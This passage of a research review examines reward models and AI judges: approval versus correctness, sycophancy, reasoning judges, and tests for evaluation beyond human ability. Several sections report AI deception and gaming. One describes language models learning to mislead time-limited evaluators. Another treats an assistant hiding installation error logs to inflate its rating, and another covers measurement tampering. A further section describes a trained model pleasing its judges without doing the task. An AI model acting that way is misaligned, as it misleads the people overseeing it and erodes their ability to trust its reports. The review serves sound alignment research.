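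These studies disagree partly because they chose different outcomes. Malik and colleagues mostly used tests with known answers, while Frick and colleagues used votes, so each benchmark was best at predicting an outcome that resembled its own labels. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final votes for style, accuracy at predicting votes became slightly less useful for predicting the outcome, while the correlations for correctness did not change. Part of a reward model's success by their measure therefore came from a shared taste in style.

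### When an error does no harm

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer another reason for the weak correlations. Accuracy treats all wrong rankings as equally bad, but some have no effect on training and others even help. In a simplified model of reinforcement learning, they show that an answer $y$ gains or loses ground at a rate of

$$\pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - V\big]$$

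where $\pi(y)$ is its current probability, $r(y)$ is its reward and $V$ is the average reward of the language model's answers.

Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. Training reinforces the best answer at a rate of $0.01 \times 1.62 = 0.016$ and the mediocre one at $0.2 \times 1.42 = 0.284$, nearly 18 times as fast. The language model may then settle on the mediocre answer for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would prevent this.

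The formula also shows that a wrong answer with too high a score has little effect if the language model almost never writes it, or if its score is still below the average. A popular falsehood may meet neither condition, because language models can readily produce it and an approval-predicting reward model would score it highly. Errors on diagnostic pairs could therefore do damage out of proportion to their share of a benchmark, at least when the language model still tends to repeat the falsehood.

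Shang and colleagues developed a version of accuracy that ignores errors on wrong answers with below-average scores. They tested it by training four language models with 13 reward models each. It usually predicted the language models' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but every version's correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. They measured improvement mainly with another reward model, ArmoRM, so the experiment shows how well these versions of accuracy predict ArmoRM's approval, which may differ from correctness.

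### When approval is the target

Many prompts have no correct answer, and for these a developer may want to predict approval. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes actual human feedback as the true reward and the reward model as a stand-in for it. By that definition, votes are the right labels, and a reward model whose scores contradict them is wrong. This is reasonable for judging the tone of a letter or choosing between two poems. Frick and colleagues add that using votes from thousands of people avoids relying on the preferences of a single language model or a small group of experts. *GrowLoop* (2026) cites *Personalized RewardBench*, which goes further in this direction by evaluating how well reward models adapt to individual preferences.

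The defence is weaker for factual questions. Someone who asks whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon presumably wants the truth, and would withdraw a vote for the false answer on learning it was false. Tan and colleagues propose judging answers first by whether they follow the instruction, then by whether they are correct, then by style. Preference could then decide between two correct answers but could not make up for an error.

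The "ties" items in RewardBench 2, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, apply a similar idea. A reward model does well if it scores every correct colour above every wrong answer, and separates right from wrong answers by more than it separates the right answers from each other. Developers could combine such checks with votes on tone and presentation, but only for questions where someone can establish which answers are correct.

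## Whether judges that reason resist approval bias

A scalar reward model scores an answer in a single pass through its network, but a generative judge can first write out a calculation or list the answer's faults. This could help it reject a popular falsehood, such as the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, by combining facts that the network represents separately. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, and the eye can make out only things wider than roughly one three-thousandth of their distance, so anything visible from the Moon would have to be over 100 kilometres wide. The Great Wall is only a few metres wide. A judge that works this out can choose the right answer even if its network associates the question with the popular one.

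Reasoning is less useful when the judge has to recall a fact, such as that cracking your knuckles is harmless, and cannot work it out. A judge can also write plausible reasons for a verdict that depends on something else, such as the user's opinion.

### What the training label rewards

Developers mostly train generative judges by reinforcement learning on human preferences, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, explain. The judge reads a prompt and two answers, writes a critique and names the better answer. Its reward is 1 if this matches the rater's choice and 0 otherwise. It makes several attempts at each pair, and training compares the reward $R_i$ of each attempt with the group's average:

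$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Attempts with a positive $A_i$ become more probable, including their reasoning, and the others become less probable.

Suppose a judge model evaluates the Great Wall pair eight times. Six times it does the calculation and chooses the true answer, and twice it relies on familiarity and chooses the false one.

| Source of the label | $A_i$ for the six correct attempts | $A_i$ for the two wrong attempts |
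|---|---|---|
| A checked answer | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| A rater who believes the misconception | −0.58 | +1.73 |

Training on the checked label encourages the calculation, while training on the rater's label discourages it and strongly reinforces the two attempts that skipped it.

A generative verifier trained on checked answers has no rater to imitate. Shen and colleagues, for example, trained their rectifier on mathematics questions with known answers. Such a verifier could still learn to favour popular answers if those were usually correct in its training data.

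A judge trained on raters' choices doesn't always learn the raters' errors. If only a minority of raters hold a misconception, the judge still gets the most reward by choosing the true answer, as in Friedl and colleagues' example of the engineer.

Telling a labeller to avoid a bias may not keep it out of the labels. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of a Gemma model that had judged answers by Claude's constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The reward model still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Because it scored answers on named criteria, the researchers could see this weight and replace it with a penalty, but a judge that reasons in free-form text has no such weight to correct.

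### Accuracy and stability

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, provide the clearest evidence that reasoning helps. They tested each of three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 10.5 percentage points, including increases from 60% to 79% on the harder chat pairs and from 77% to 96% on mathematics and code. Reasoning took less than twice the computation, while putting seven worked examples in the prompt took eight times as much and added only 4.5 points. But the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, remained below 50% on harder chat and safety even with reasoning.

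The researchers also measured how often the 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict after a change to the prompt or answers.

| Change | Same verdict without reasoning | Same verdict with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence about one assistant | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Name of the supposed author, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
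| Author's supposed demographic identity | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Answers in reverse order | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Longer version of the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Reasoning raised average consistency across all six changes from about 85% to 91%. Most of this gain may have little to do with resisting bias, since reasoning also helped when the added sentence was irrelevant. The claim about majority opinion changed more verdicts than the irrelevant sentence did, by 2.6 percentage points without reasoning and 2.0 points with it, which is nearly the same gap. The irrelevant sentence was an imperfect control because it praised one assistant for volunteering at an animal shelter.

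The study collected no human judgements, so it does not show whether people would respond to these changes the same way. In the earlier comparisons, people and reward models often disagreed about length, so a judge's resistance to padding is not good evidence that it resists human error.

Reasoning may make judges more stable by making them more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges of different strengths and found that more accurate judges changed their verdicts less often when the answers swapped places (a correlation of −0.96). The strongest judges still changed 12–15% of their verdicts. The comparison did not separate reasoning from other differences between the models.

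*Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that reasoning can help a model recognise bias itself. The researchers trained a separate model to read another judge's verdict, explain whether it was biased and, if so, prompt the judge to reconsider. They trained one version on written explanations and another only on "biased" and "not biased" labels. In the training data, the longer answer and the supposed majority choice were always wrong. The researchers then tested both versions on cases where these answers were always right. The version trained only on labels misclassified most of these cases, and its accuracy on length bias fell to zero. The version trained on explanations remained accurate, so it had not simply learned to distrust long or popular answers.

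An 8-billion-parameter bias detector raised the accuracy of eight judges by 18.5% on average. The gain was largest on pairs of mathematics answers where one was correct but showed no working and the other gave a full but wrong solution. When the prompt included a false claim about majority opinion, the detector raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 51.8% to 58.8%. That test used Chatbot Arena votes as the correct choices, so the improvement shows that GPT-4o became better at predicting human approval, not truth.

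### Facts, preferences and the appearance of thought

In 2025, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, compared models trained to reason at length with related models that were not. They added false claims that most people favoured a wrong answer, or that an authority supported it. The judges then chose between two answers from preference datasets, or among ten options on factual questions. Averaging the published results over four datasets of each kind gives these changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

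| Judge | Majority claim, preferences | Majority claim, facts | Authority claim, preferences | Authority claim, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −32.5 | −3.3 | −0.3 | −22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasons) | −20.5 | −2.3 | +2.5 | −11.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −36.5 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −13.8 |
| The same Llama trained on R1's reasoning | −27.8 | −3.0 | +3.0 | −19.8 |
| GPT-4o | −7.3 | −1.0 | +5.3 | −6.5 |

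Wang, Lou and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more robust than others on factual questions. R1 was more robust than V3, but authority claims misled the Llama model more after it was trained to reason. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, did better than both reasoning models in every column. Small differences in these results mean little, because the reasoning Llama's accuracy on mathematics without any cue was 37% in one experiment and 57% in another.

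Majority claims harmed judgements far more on preference questions than on factual ones. When the correct label is whatever people prefer, a claim about what most people prefer is relevant evidence, so a judge that tries to predict approval should give it some weight, even though the claims in this test were false. A judge that can work out the answer to a factual question has less reason to rely on such a claim.

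Some of these biases probably affect people too. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references swayed both human and model judges. Wang, Lou and colleagues compare R1's reasoning about majority claims with human conformity. R1 often began with an independent assessment, then changed its criteria until they agreed with the majority. The researchers did not show people the same pairs, so the size of any shared bias is unknown.

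Reasoning can also introduce a weakness. In *The Emperor's New Chain-of-Thought*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) inserted phrases such as "wait, let me think about it" before a wrong answer. On one preference dataset, R1's accuracy fell from 49% to 37%, while V3's fell from 43% to 38%. The wrong answer always came second, and reasoning models in the earlier study tended to prefer later answers, which may help explain why R1 was near chance even without the inserted phrase.

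They also added short arguments for the wrong answer after both answers. The most effective were simple appeals such as "most experts agree", which lowered average accuracy on preferences from 68% to 42%. More elaborate false reasoning did less damage. Reasoning models resisted it better than other models on factual questions, but were more easily misled on preferences when the argument was worded as if reconsidering an initial view, with a word like "wait". An appeal to experts could well sway people too. It is less clear that anyone would prefer an answer because "wait" came before it, and the study has no human ratings of either.

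### Sycophancy with and without reasoning

In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models multiple-choice questions and then suggested a wrong answer, either as the user's own view or as a Stanford professor's. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer for the suggested one, first when asked for only an answer and then when asked to reason step by step.

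| Model | User's suggestion | Professor's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3% → 8.2% | 83.9% → 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% → 25.1% | 50.7% → 18.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% → 23.9% | 77.3% → 44.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% → 14.5% | 50.4% → 23.3% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% → 1.3% | 21.8% → 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% → 17.2% | 16.0% → 25.1% |

Reasoning reduced sycophancy in five of the six models, often by more than half, but increased it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Less sycophancy did not always mean better answers. With reasoning, Llama switched to an option that was neither its original answer nor the suggested one in 31–37% of cases, compared with 4–5% without reasoning. If the original answer was correct, both the suggestion and the new answer were wrong.

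When a model still chose the suggested answer, its reasoning often did not reveal why. Most often, the reasoning supported a different answer, or none, and the conclusion then switched abruptly to the suggested one. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that supported the suggestion. On questions without a correct answer, it tended to list only the advantages of the suggested side. Someone who read only the reasoning might attribute an error to poor arithmetic when the user's opinion had caused it.

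The models did not always decide first and then write reasoning to justify the decision. Feng and colleagues measured how strongly three open models leaned toward each answer at ten points in the text, and found that this leaning often shifted gradually. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) provides further evidence from models that answer questions about images. On a task that required a lot of reasoning, restoring the reasoning a model had produced without pressure corrected most of its sycophantic answers. The same study found no consistent relationship between the length of the reasoning and sycophancy.

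Other work from the second half of 2026 is also less encouraging than Feng and colleagues' averages. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that pressure increased sycophancy to a similar extent in models with and without reasoning. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested models on self-contradictory mathematics problems. GPT-5.2, at its high reasoning setting, was sycophantic on 36% of them, or 70% once the researchers excluded samples beyond its ability. Further preference training made sycophantic failures more common, as we would expect if the training label matters.

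*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested other cognitive biases by comparing reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models in four families. It varied the reasoning limit from 0 to 8,192 tokens and recorded how many tokens each model used. No reasoning model was less biased than its counterpart, and bias did not reliably fall as reasoning grew longer. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) describes some earlier findings that reasoning reduces social bias and others that reasoning increases it.

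People also show cognitive and social biases, such as deference to a user or an expert. These experiments mostly concern models that answer questions, which is a different task from judging. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models were more likely to accept a user's counterargument when it came as a reply to their own answer than when they judged both views side by side. A judge that compares two answers may therefore be less sycophantic than the same model in conversation.

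### Right verdicts with faulty reasons

A judge that chooses between two answers at random is right half the time, so a correct verdict is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a correct answer to a mathematics problem with many possible answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore compared judges' critiques with those that human annotators had written for the same pairs. When the verdict was correct, the critique was still faulty 44% of the time for RM-R1, a trained judge with 7 billion parameters, and 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

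Guessing could account for rates of this size. If a judge decides some pairs for sound reasons and guesses on the rest, its overall accuracy $a$ determines the share of its correct verdicts that are lucky:

$$\text{lucky share} = \frac{1-a}{a}$$

If a judge choosing between two answers guesses at random whenever it can't tell which is better, then at 75% accuracy one third of its correct verdicts are lucky. Lucky verdicts get the same reward as well-reasoned ones, so training may reinforce whatever reasoning led to them.

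A critique counts as "faulty" here if it did not sufficiently match the main points of the human critique, so some "faulty" critiques may have found a real fault that the annotator missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the critiques matched, and it agreed with the researchers on about 92% of a sample of 49.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini. The two models' verdicts were about equally accurate, but o3-mini gave far fewer of the reasons that human experts gave. In one example, the prompt asked for short advertisements for a product called Tips. The human expert and o3 noticed that one response exceeded the length limit and omitted the product's name. o3-mini chose the same response as they did, but praised its labels and emoji. This looks more like relying on surface features than predicting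 what the expert cared about.

Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a judge both for correct verdicts and for reasons that matched those of human experts. It scored 7 points higher on JudgeBench than a judge rewarded only for correct verdicts. JudgeBench's labels are based on checked answers, so the gain shows that imitating human reasons can make a judge more accurate. It would make a judge less accurate on questions where the experts' reasons were wrong.

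People's stated reasons are also an imperfect guide to what influenced their decisions. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates in which one side's argument exploited a cognitive bias. Those who explained their decisions sided with that debater in 121 of 196 cases (62%). Among those who said they had relied mainly on physical evidence, the figure was 69%. A judge model trained to match such decisions and explanations could learn the same biases and give reasoning that looks sound.

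### Reasoning judges in training

To see whether reasoning judges give better rewards, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used them to train other language models. In place of human raters they used the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they call the gold-standard judge. The experiment had three steps:

1. The gold-standard judge scored answers to a wide range of prompts from 0 to 9.
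2. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce these scores. Some learned to give a score directly. Others first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, then earned rewards for scores close to its own.
3. Each trained judge supplied the rewards for training three small language models, and the gold-standard judge scored the results on 1,000 new prompts.

Almost every language model eventually earned close to the maximum score from the judge used to train it. With non-reasoning judges, the scores from the gold-standard judge rose and then fell, because the language models had learned to exploit errors in the training judge that the gold-standard judge did not share. Using a larger non-reasoning judge delayed this decline but did not prevent it. With reasoning judges, the gold-standard judge's scores kept rising.

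Agreement measured beforehand did not predict this difference. A non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters, aided by scoring guidelines from the gold-standard judge, had an agreement score of 89.7, where 100 is perfect. A reasoning judge with 8 billion parameters scored 89.3, but only the reasoning judge led to lasting gains. Reasoning judges that had not imitated the gold-standard judge's reasoning led to the same decline as non-reasoning judges, and judges that learned shorter reasoning gave weaker results.

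However, when the researchers read the outputs of the highest-scoring language model, they found that it had learned to please the judges without doing what the prompts asked. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, also overrated these outputs. On a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the small model ranked above Gemini 2.5.

If we treat the gold-standard judge as the rater, reasoning made the trained judges better at predicting approval, including approval of bad answers. A judge that tracked quality would have given those answers low scores. The trained judges may have learned to approve them by imitating the gold-standard judge's reasoning, or the weakness may be common to language models, as GPT-4.1's verdicts suggest. People probably don't share it, since the researchers recognised the problem once they read the outputs. The experiment did not measure truth or human approval,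 so it cannot show how a reasoning judge trained on human labels would treat a human misconception.

### Comparisons still to be made

None of these studies trains the same network in four versions, on checked answers or human preferences and with or without reasoning, and then tests them all on diagnostic pairs. That experiment would separate the effect of the label from the effect of reasoning. If reasoning alone reduces approval bias, a reasoning judge trained on raters' preferences should choose the true answer more often than a non-reasoning judge trained on the same labels. If the label matters more, both judges should make the raters' mistakes, and the reasoning judge might make them more consistently.

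A test of whether reasoning helps judges resist approval bias would need some misconceptions that a judge can refute by calculation and others that it can refute only by recalling a fact. If reasoning helped only with the first kind, the benefit would come from working out answers, and the judge might still follow its raters when it couldn't work out the answer. Researchers would also need human votes on the same pairs of responses, which almost all work on reasoning judges lacks.

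## Whether known human errors can stand in for judgements beyond human ability

Developers would like reward models to judge answers that no person can check, such as a proof too long for anyone to follow. Nobody can test a reward model on such answers directly, because nobody can label them. Researchers instead test it on errors that many people make but someone else can correct, and then have to argue that the results also apply to answers no one can check.

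### The wind-tunnel analogy

Clymer and colleagues compare their distribution shifts to the wind tunnels and pressure chambers that engineers use to test aircraft parts before flight. In their example, a developer trains a reward model to judge grocery lists for healthy meals, then relies on it to judge research that makes sweeping advances in AI safety. They argue that if a reward model trained on simple mathematics also judges university problems well, it is more likely to handle even harder ones. Some of their extreme shifts imitate this increase in difficulty. In one, the model learns to prefer programs with one bug to programs with four or more, and then has to judge better programs.

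The best evidence for the analogy is that small models predicted the behaviour of larger ones. Across the shifts, the correlation with LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 0.74 for the 3-billion-parameter model to 0.90 for the 7-billion and 0.95 for the 13-billion. A developer could therefore have used a small model to learn which shifts a larger one would handle poorly.

The largest of these models is about ten times the size of the smallest, and the correlation weakens as the gap in size grows. If every further tenfold increase weakened it by the same factor, the smallest model's results would correlate at only 0.55 with those of a model with 300 billion parameters. This estimate may be too low, because the smallest model was a separate reproduction of LLaMA and might have differed for reasons other than size.

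The correlations also show only that a small model's results on a shift predict a large model's results on the same shift. For the analogy to hold, results on known human errors would have to predict results on different questions, which people cannot judge at all. Aircraft engineers can extrapolate from a scale model to a full-sized wing because they know which quantities must match between the two, such as the Reynolds number (the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in a flow). Nobody has identified such a quantity for reward models.

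Results within the benchmark suggest caution. Contrast-consistent search had the highest average differential elicitation on probing shifts (0.16), but on extreme shifts (−0.20) only random directions did worse. A developer deciding whether to use it would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which set of known shifts they trusted.

### How corrected errors differ from uncorrectable ones

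A misconception is useful for testing only once somebody has written down the correction, so both are probably in the network's pretraining data. This makes the tests too easy in one respect, because the network only has to recall the right answer or recognise the way people write when they debunk a myth. On a question that nobody has answered, it would have to work the answer out. The tests are too hard in another respect, because a reward model that favours familiar claims will tend to choose the popular falsehood, whereas an unanswered question may have no familiar wrong answer.

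Tests built on known human errors are too easy because some people get the questions right. A reward model that imitates a well-informed person will pass a test on the Great Wall, but it would fail on a question that everyone gets wrong. And if 30% of raters know the right answer, their votes raise its score during training, which can't happen when the question is beyond human ability.

Clymer and colleagues concede that a language model could do well on every task in their benchmark by imitating human judgements, and that methods that help on the benchmark may not help with superhuman tasks. A developer who used the benchmark to choose a training method might pick the one whose models best imitate careful people. Such a model would agree with its evaluators everywhere, an outcome that Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorems allow even after perfect feedback. If the benchmark had more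 questions of the same kind, a model could still do well on it by imitation.

Tests that use known human errors are too hard because those errors are usually short and predictable. A network needs only a feature for common belief to reproduce the popular answer about knuckle cracking. It might have to simulate an engineer reading a 10,000-line program to predict how the engineer would misjudge it, and judging the program itself could be simpler. The weak-to-strong results are consistent with this, since students filtered out irregular errors and copied predictable ones. However, raters who cannot follow an answer may rely on simple cues such as confidence and tidy presentation, which would make their errors on the hardest questions as easy to predict as any misconception.

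These differences bias a reward model's score on known errors in opposite directions, so the score is neither an upper nor a lower bound on how well the model would do beyond human ability. Other stand-ins avoid some of these problems by making people unreliable in a different way.

| Stand-in | What researchers vary | What they hold fixed | Where the truth comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Minutes per answer | The question and the rater's skill | People without a time limit, or thorough tests |
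| Partial view | What the rater can see | The rater's reasoning and values | The complete record |
| Tampered measurements | Whether the measurements are reliable | The outcome they are meant to measure | The people or models that label the examples |
| Later-revealed truth | When the answer becomes known | The rater's full ability | A proof checker or a later observation |

### Raters with too little time

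Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave evaluators tasks that they could probably have judged well with more time. In one task, 35 experienced readers received a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, two possible answers, and a language model's choice and argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Three to five people with no time limit had supplied the true answer. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed every test the dataset had for it, 34 on average.

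The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task from language models before and after reinforcement learning. For the reading task, one reward model imitated people's verdicts on such arguments, and another predicted general preferences from Chatbot Arena. Training barely improved the language models' correctness, but evaluators approved of their answers more often. The false-approval rate below is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that the language model got wrong both before and after training.

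| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The programming reward was a fixed rule, not a trained reward model. It accepted any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests of their own. The rule's verdicts correlated with the evaluators' at 0.59, while the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63. Correctness correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49. A crude rule therefore predicted the evaluators' verdicts on this task better than correctness did, which suggests that errors on difficult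 work can be very predictable. This weakens the argument that misconceptions are unusually easy to simulate.

The reading results are harder to interpret. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that neither reward model had seen the passage and that the language model had seen only its opening. By GPT-4o's estimate, about 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original settings, the language model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

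They then supplied the full passages, used the newer Llama 3.1 and had the language model reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only this setting and did not repeat the human evaluations. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same problem, with about a third of the prompts cut short.

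Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They defend the design by pointing out that people with limited time can't check long articles either, and that developers with less computing power often have to shorten prompts.

Whichever side is right about realism, a reward model without access to the passage can only score how plausible an argument sounds, so its failure is weak evidence about how a reward model would generalise if it had the passage. The corrected experiment is mildly encouraging, because a reward model trained on ordinary preferences rewarded right answers once it could check them. But a careful reader would also have approved of those answers, so the result doesn't show whether the model generalised toward the truth or toward predicted human approval.

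The study also gives evidence that deliberately planted errors can be poor stand-ins for errors that nobody planted. Earlier researchers had built a probe that detected flawed programs from a language model deliberately trained to write them, with an AUROC of 99.3%. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe, with several improvements, on programs from their own model, which had not been deliberately trained to make errors, and it did little better than guessing.

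### Raters who see only part of the situation

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study raters who reason well but can't see some of the evidence. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software on a user's computer and can add a command that hides error messages. The rater sees only the log. An empty log might mean that the assistant skipped the installation, or that the installation failed and the assistant hid the errors.

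Let $s$ be what actually happened, $o(s)$ what the rater saw, $B$ the probability that the rater gives to each possible course of events, and $G$ the true value of an outcome. With unlimited comparisons, and if the same events always produce the same log, standard training learns the value

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

Suppose a failed installation with a visible error is worth −3, a hidden failure −4 and a skipped installation 0. If the rater thinks there is a 25% chance that an empty log comes from a hidden failure rather than a skipped installation, the rater will score it −1. Hiding the error therefore scores two points better than showing it, although it is one point worse. The assistant would have no reason to hide errors from a rater who put the chance above 75%.

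Lang and colleagues prove that when such training selects behaviour that is not truly optimal, and rejects behaviour that is, the result has at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, in which the assistant scores higher by making the rater overestimate it more. The other is overjustification, in which it gives up real value to avoid being underestimated, for example by filling the log with unwanted details.

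Errors caused by a rater's partial view avoid one problem with misconceptions, because no website documents what a rater will wrongly infer from a new log. But anyone who sees the full record can correct these errors, so a reward model could still pass the test by imitating someone who has seen it. The rater's mistake may also depend on something as simple as whether the log is empty, which would make it easy to predict. The theorem assumes unlimited labels that contain the error, so it does not show how a reward model would generalise from cases where the rater saw everything.

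Researchers can reduce the effect of a rater's known blind spot by modelling it. Lang and colleagues simulated a rater in four versions of their examples. Standard training never found the best behaviour, but training that accounted for the rater's limited view found it in three of the four. They attribute one of these three successes to luck, because the rater's choices did not contain enough information to determine the right values.

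Showing a rater more evidence doesn't help when the rater cannot understand it. Lang and Forré distinguish a lack of evidence from a lack of competence with the example of an attempted proof, which a person may be able to read in full without being able to tell whether it is correct. They treat both cases the same way mathematically, but for a reward model the two may differ a great deal. A network can predict a rater who lacks evidence by ignoring the same evidence, but to predict a rater who lacks competence, it has to represent how that person reasons or which cues they rely on instead.

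### Tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) replaces raters with measurements that can be fooled. One of its four datasets recreates the SmartVault in short Python programs. Each program puts a diamond in a vault, a protector and a robber act on the vault, and three checks then report whether a diamond seems to be there. In some programs the diamond is gone, but the code has been changed so that all three checks still come out positive. The other datasets use stories about an AI that has to earn a profit, edited texts, and functions that may pass their tests without being correct.

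Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they sometimes don't. A model can train on the measurements in both parts but has no access to the truth in the untrusted part, where it must score real successes above fake ones. For a reward model, the trusted part corresponds to questions that people judge reliably, and a fake success corresponds to a wrong answer that every rater approves.

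Because the measurements are the same for real and fake successes, a model that only predicted them would do no better than chance at telling them apart. On the vault programs, four methods beat simple fine-tuning but did worse than a probe trained on the truth. On the stories, probes trained only on the trusted part did worse than chance, tending to score fakes above real successes. Training on correct labels for easy cases had led them to the wrong ranking, much as some reward models scored the tempting answer above the correct one on the Cognitive Reflection Test.

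The most successful method on the stories used cases where the measurements disagreed, since disagreement suggests that something has interfered with one of them. Developers could try the same with raters by showing different people different parts of the evidence and studying the answers they disagree about. This would miss errors that all the raters share.

Roger and colleagues acknowledge how artificial their datasets are. The prompts for the functions include their tests, which makes tampering easier to predict, and GPT-4 supplied both the measurements and the ground truth for the stories. The datasets avoid the problem of documented corrections, because no text explains whether a particular generated program still contains a diamond. But people understand every example well enough to construct or check it, so the datasets are still too easy to be a guide to judgements no human can make.

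### Answers that become known later

The closest stand-in would be a question that no available rater can answer, but whose answer becomes known in some other way. Friedl and colleagues give the historical example of Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846, Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope, about one degree from its calculated position. A reward model asked in 1845 to choose between two proposed positions could not have imitated someone who had seen the planet, although it could have imitated the best astronomers' calculations.

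Clymer and colleagues suggest using next-word prediction as a test, since language models already outperform people at it. Researchers can check the answer by revealing the rest of the text. But language models are pretrained on this task, so the untuned model already tends to choose the right continuation, and a reward model that merely favours probable text would appear to track correctness. A failure would be more informative than a success, because it would show that reward training had made the score stop reflecting something the network could do well.

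Formal proofs offer a stricter test, because they are written in a language that lets a program check every step. Researchers would give the raters and the reward model an ordinary written version and hold back the program's verdict for the test. This works even when nobody can follow the proof, provided the formal statement matches the written one. Mathematics is still a favourable case for reward models, because a generative judge can check the reasoning line by line, which isn't possible for many important questions. Developers may also have trained the base model on formally checked proofs.

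Forecasts cover a much wider range of subjects, but their outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose raters always make the best possible judgement given the evidence at the time, and are right on about 700 of 1,000 questions. If researchers select the other 300 or so as diagnostic pairs, a reward model that weighs the evidence perfectly will get all of them wrong and score 0%, the same as a model that predicts approval. To avoid this, researchers can use facts that are already settled when the raters judge but that nobody has yet observed, as Neptune's position was, or measurements that a laboratory has taken but not published.

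### A study that would separate the three views

A useful study could combine formally checked mathematics with unpublished measurements, all newer than the base model's pretraining data. It would have five steps:

1. Collect pairs of right and wrong answers, some on subjects that raters judge well and 1,000 on harder subjects. Use only the easier subjects for training.
2. Have several raters judge every pair, and record their choices before anyone reveals the answers to the harder questions. Researchers then can't choose the raters or questions that suit their own view.
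3. Train one reward model on the raters' labels and another on the same pairs with the errors corrected. Repeat both with a different base model.
4. Reveal the answers to the 1,000 harder pairs, and compare each reward model's choices with the truth and with the recorded votes.
5. Tune another copy of each base model on correct labels for separate questions of the harder kind, to estimate what it can judge.

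Suppose this last copy reaches 80% accuracy, and most raters are wrong on 300 of the 1,000 pairs. The table shows what each view, in its purest form, predicts.

| View | Accuracy on the 700 pairs raters got right | Accuracy on the 300 they got wrong | If the base model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model predicts the rater | Near 100% | Near 0% | Same choices, if both can predict the raters |
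| The model recognises correct answers | About 80% | About 80% | Accuracy changes only with ability |
| The model learns neither | Depends on features such as length and familiarity | Similar, if those features are equally common in both groups | Choices change, even between equally able models |

The reward model trained on the corrected labels would help explain a result near 0%. If it did much better, the errors in the original labels would be the likely cause. If it did just as badly, training would seem to favour predicting the rater even without errors to learn from. Researchers would also have to measure the 80% separately for the two groups of pairs, since questions that mislead raters may be harder for the network too.

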